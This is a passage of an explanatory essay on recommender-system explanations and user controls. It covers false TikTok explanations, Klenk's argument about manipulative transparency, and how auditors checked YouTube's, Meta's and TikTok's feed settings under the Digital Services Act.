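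But the explanation has to be true. Solarova and colleagues cite a study in which TikTok gave the explanation "You commented on similar videos" for 34 per cent of the videos it showed to accounts that had never commented on anything.

*Algorithmic transparency and manipulation* (Klenk 2023) argues that even true explanations can be manipulative. It discusses FICO, the credit-scoring system that over 90 per cent of American lenders use. The philosopher Hao Wang had argued that publishing FICO's criteria teaches borrowers to treat them as natural and objective, which benefits lenders. Klenk thinks such openness becomes manipulative if the company doesn't care whether it reveals reasons to people. The same would apply to a platform that explained its recommendations only to look trustworthy.

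Controls may matter more than explanations, because they let people act on reasons they already have. Carroll and colleagues suggest that Meta could ask people how much time they want to spend on Facebook next month and have its recommenders take the answer into account. If Meta kept to that answer even when people would have scrolled for longer, it would be maximising engagement within a limit users had set.

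Whether existing controls set such a limit depends on how much they change the feed. Solarova and colleagues compared how auditors checked this in the first reports under the Digital Services Act, which covered August 2023 to June 2024. YouTube's auditors looked at recommendations before and after changing the settings and concluded that the settings influenced them, but did not report how much. Meta's auditors confirmed that users could easily find and change the options. Their reports on Facebook and Instagram were nearly identical, although the two services differ.

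TikTok's auditors, from the accounting firm KPMG, were more candid, saying they couldn't confirm that the options had properly altered the recommendations throughout the period because they "could not obtain sufficient evidence to assess all the changes made" to the system. TikTok received a negative conclusion, although Solarova and colleagues consider the evidence behind YouTube's and Meta's positive conclusions no stronger.

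KPMG couldn't establish that TikTok's options worked all year, but that doesn't show that they failed. Solarova and colleagues saw only the public versions of the reports, so the confidential ones may contain better tests. But checking that a button exists, as Meta's auditors did, can't show whether using it changes the feed. In Mozilla's experiment, YouTube's "Not interested" button worked but prevented few of the unwanted recommendations.
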